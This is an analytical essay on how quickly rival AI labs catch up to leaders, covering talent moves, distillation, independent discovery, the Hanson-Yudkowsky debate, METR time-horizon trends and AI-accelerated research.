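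Even a partial description of a rival's method can help a lot. The academics who built RoseTTAFold, a rival to DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2, knew only the outline of DeepMind's design. According to Epoch AI, they knew that it used attention and predicted a protein's shape directly from sets of related sequences, but not its specific architecture, loss functions or training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold's paper came out. RoseTTAFold was still only about ten points less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Because it also used less compute, that gap is a rough upper limit on how much accuracy the unpublished details added.

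A launch also shows rivals that a capability is possible, even if the developer explains nothing. If rivals respond to that proof, they should start or enlarge similar projects soon after the launch, and several should finish close together. The reasoning models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google released within about three months of o1-preview fit this pattern. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. It will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one. If a rival's launch reveals which idea works, it will need only one month. A company that sells a product based on such an insight therefore gives away part of the insight's value, even if it keeps the details secret. It is hard to say how much this effect sped up rivals after o1, because OpenAI's announcement also named the general method.

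If insights spread mainly through staff who take their experience to new employers, companies that hire from the leader should catch up quickly and those that can't should fall behind. Anthropic and Mistral fit this prediction, since their founders came from OpenAI, Meta and Google's DeepMind. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini, left for OpenAI to lead research on new architectures. The same week John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold project, left Google for Anthropic, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Less than two years earlier, Google had spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought Shazeer back from his start-up, according to 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and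 had joined Meta by August, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

Outsiders rarely learn what a new employee passes on, and one attempt to prove it in court failed. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to Grok, when they left for OpenAI. A judge dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take trade secrets, or that Li had disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had also not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. The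 case was about specific secrets, so the ruling does not settle how much the engineers' general experience helped OpenAI.

Apple brought a similar case against OpenAI in 2026, though it concerns consumer hardware, not language models. In its countersuit, OpenAI alleges that 400 workers had left Apple to join it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

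Hiring probably explains less of the Chinese developers' pace. Ho notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Meta took more than a year to recover after its hiring spree, which also suggests that hiring works slowly.

If followers rely on distillation, they should do best at skills visible in a model's answers and slow down when they lose access to the leader's models. The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is weak evidence for this. Another kind of evidence comes from family trees that group models by the words and phrases they overuse. One such tree could be read as showing that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight this deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

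Finally, several labs may develop the same capability independently. If so, some should have started work before the leader's launch, and a few should match it too soon to be responding to it. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before OpenAI published GPT-3, and DeepSeek published the training algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1-preview. The rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks would also fit, because such speed is easier to explain if Anthropic was already close. Ho adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so two weeks would understate OpenAI's lead.

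Independent discovery can produce a short lag even when an insight is very hard to find. Suppose five labs are looking for the same method, none learns anything from the others, and each has a constant chance per month of finding it, such that a lab working alone would need two years on average. The expected wait for the first discovery is 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 months, and the second follows after another

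24 ÷ 4 = 6 months

on average. An outsider would see a six-month lag and might conclude that the method was easy.

### How much a short lag should change one's mind

All five explanations are compatible with insights that matter a great deal. A small calculation shows how much this weakens the argument from short lags. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that undisclosed insights drive most of the leader's progress and a 50% chance that shared methods and compute do. Suppose also that in the second case, a rival has a 90% chance of catching up within a year.

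If secrets never leaked, the chance of such a short lag under the first hypothesis might be only 10%. Seeing one would then cut the probability that hidden insights drive progress to

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the industry is leaky, meaning that rivals soon learn or rediscover one another's secrets. In a leaky industry, the chance of a short lag is 90% even if secrets drive progress. The overall chance of a short lag under the first hypothesis becomes

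0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and the probability that hidden insights drive progress falls only from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.9) = 45%.

More cases add little evidence if leakiness is a lasting feature of the industry. Five short lags in a row would then lower the probability that secrets drove progress only to 44%, because a leaky industry would produce short lags whether or not secrets drove progress. If each secret leaked or stayed hidden independently of the others, five short lags would lower the probability to 27%.

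These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks leaks are rare should change their view much more. The calculation also shows that short lags are good evidence of leaks if secrets do drive progress, because a single short lag then raises the probability that the industry is leaky from 80% to 97%.

### The 2008 debate, scored in 2023

The 2023 essay on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky scored each prediction by whose view would have left a believer less surprised by later events. It gave Hanson a clear win on whether improvements would spread. Most AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so a better transformer could help with speech, text and images. It also favored him on whether AIs could share what they had learned, because developers often reuse parts of one trained network in another.

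Commenters disputed the second verdict most strongly. One wrote that exchanging knowledge directly between two language models seemed almost impossible. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. The essay had cited image models that researchers can merge by averaging their weights, and a defender pointed to similar results with language models. But this usually works only if the models shared the early part of their training, and rival companies' models did not.

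Another commenter thought the essay had misread Yudkowsky's claim about spreading improvements, and that he had not meant it to cover researchers improving the transformer. If the claim was only about an AI that rewrites itself, the lags between today's companies do not test it. Others objected that Hanson's broader view of AI had held up badly. He had admired Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, and expected AIs to use it well before they could read ordinary writing. The essay itself counted Cyc as a win for Yudkowsky.

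The objections do little to weaken Hanson's verdict on methods. Developers do learn from one another's methods, while what a model has learned reaches a rival's model mainly through the first model's outputs. However, this verdict is about whether methods stay exclusive to one developer. The essay's verdict on how many insights progress required was much more tentative.

One commenter proposed a thought experiment to compare the importance of chips and insights. If someone had sent modern chips back to 2008, researchers might eventually have invented transformers to run on them. The commenter thought that if someone had instead sent back the transformer paper and a few others, researchers would have got pretty far, pretty quickly, even on 2008 hardware. The essay's author thought that progress had depended on far more compute than Yudkowsky expected. Nobody can run the experiment, but the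 insights in it are published papers, which were exclusive to their authors for hardly any time.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, criticised another of Yudkowsky's expectations, that a small group would build the decisive AI. He argued that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, that many labs had roughly equally good approaches, and that most of the variation between them came from how big a bet each was willing to make. Another participant replied that teams of about ten people often outperform teams of a thousand in software, and that AI tools could strengthen this tendency. That participant later grew more doubtful, partly because OpenAI listed almost 300 contributors to GPT-4.

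Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's broader case for gradual change by saying that their views predict much the same near future. He expected business as usual until AI suddenly transforms the world. He added that AlphaGo had surprised people who shared Hanson's outlook, and that people can always find a smooth trend afterwards. Christiano replied that if they agreed about the next few years, Yudkowsky could not later claim those years as evidence for his view.

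Short lags count against Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that incompatible designs would keep one lab's improvements from spreading to others, but they provide little evidence about whether a future system might improve too fast for anyone to copy it in time.

### An insight that nobody has found yet

The argument from short lags also doesn't apply to insights that no company has. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects language models to fall short of superintelligence and a different kind of AI to reach it. He accepts that language models have advanced through enormous amounts of compute and research, and thinks they needed so much because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has.

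Byrnes points out that the instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and that people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He guesses that an AI based on the brain's principles could train on something like a single gaming chip. He thinks that once such an AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research.

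Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though no one has found it, because simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He also compares the search to the one for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved when he wrote, since even an elegant proof can take many years to find.

The brain is good evidence that a very efficient way of learning exists, but weaker evidence that people could soon discover it, since, as Byrnes himself says, nobody knows how the cortex works. Events since 2025 have also counted against his low expectations of language models. By late 2026 they were doing a growing share of AI research and had solved major open problems in mathematics, although he had predicted that they would remain ordinary productivity tools and not become independent researchers.

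If Byrnes is right about the undiscovered method, one lab might not have it to itself for long. He expects the relevant research to come from people who experiment with small models and publish their results, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the finished system. But he also expects the change from an unimpressive system to superintelligence to take at most two years, and possibly a single training run, so a lag of a few weeks could be decisive.

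### How the same lag can become a larger gap

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower stays a fixed time behind, the leader's tasks are longer than the follower's by a factor of

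2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

The next table applies this to lags of four and nine months. The earlier doubling times come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Doubling time | Leader's advantage at 4 months | Leader's advantage at 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
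| Early to mid-2025 | 135 days | 1.9 times | 4.1 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 5.7 times |

At the long-run rate, a follower four months behind could handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. At the November 2026 rate, it would have to cut its lag to about two months to stay that close. So whenever progress speeds up, a steady lag means a growing gap in capability.

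Even if the doubling time does not change, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in hours as the leader's horizon grows. At the November rate, a follower four months behind a leader with a one-hour horizon would have a horizon about half an hour shorter. If the leader's horizon were 27 hours, the highest that METR reported for a public model, the gap would be more than 14 hours.

These are illustrations, not measurements of any company's lead. METR's tasks are mostly software work, while the published lags come from many kinds of test. A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as useful. The conversion still matters for judging secrets, because a secret that stays exclusive for four months gives its owner a larger advantage in 2026 than it would have in 2024.

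### Leaders that use unreleased models for research

A leading lab can also use a model for its own research before anyone else has access. In April 2026, Ho thought that the resulting gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but that they could later widen the gap even if rivals' share of compute stayed the same.

By autumn the effect looked larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research.

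The usual measure of lag would be slow to reflect such a change. Suppose a follower is four months behind and both companies improve at the same pace, until the leader doubles its pace. Six months later, the follower has made six months of progress at the old pace and the leader has made twelve, so the leader is ahead by ten months of progress instead of four. Yet the leader was at the follower's current level only five months earlier, so the backward-looking gap has risen only from four months to five. The forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level at the old pace, has risen from four months to ten.

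This example unrealistically assumes that the follower gets no help from AI. Moonshot used an early version of Kimi K3 in its own engineering, and any developer can pay for the leaders' released models. The leader's extra advantage comes only from having unreleased models that are better than what others can use, and more chips to run them on.

It is also uncertain how long the acceleration can continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three steps. Better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He raised his estimate for the first step considerably, but for the second only slightly. Research had sped up about twofold without a shortage of compute for experiments, which rules out the strictest claims about how compute limits research speed, though a shortage could still slow research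 later.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.
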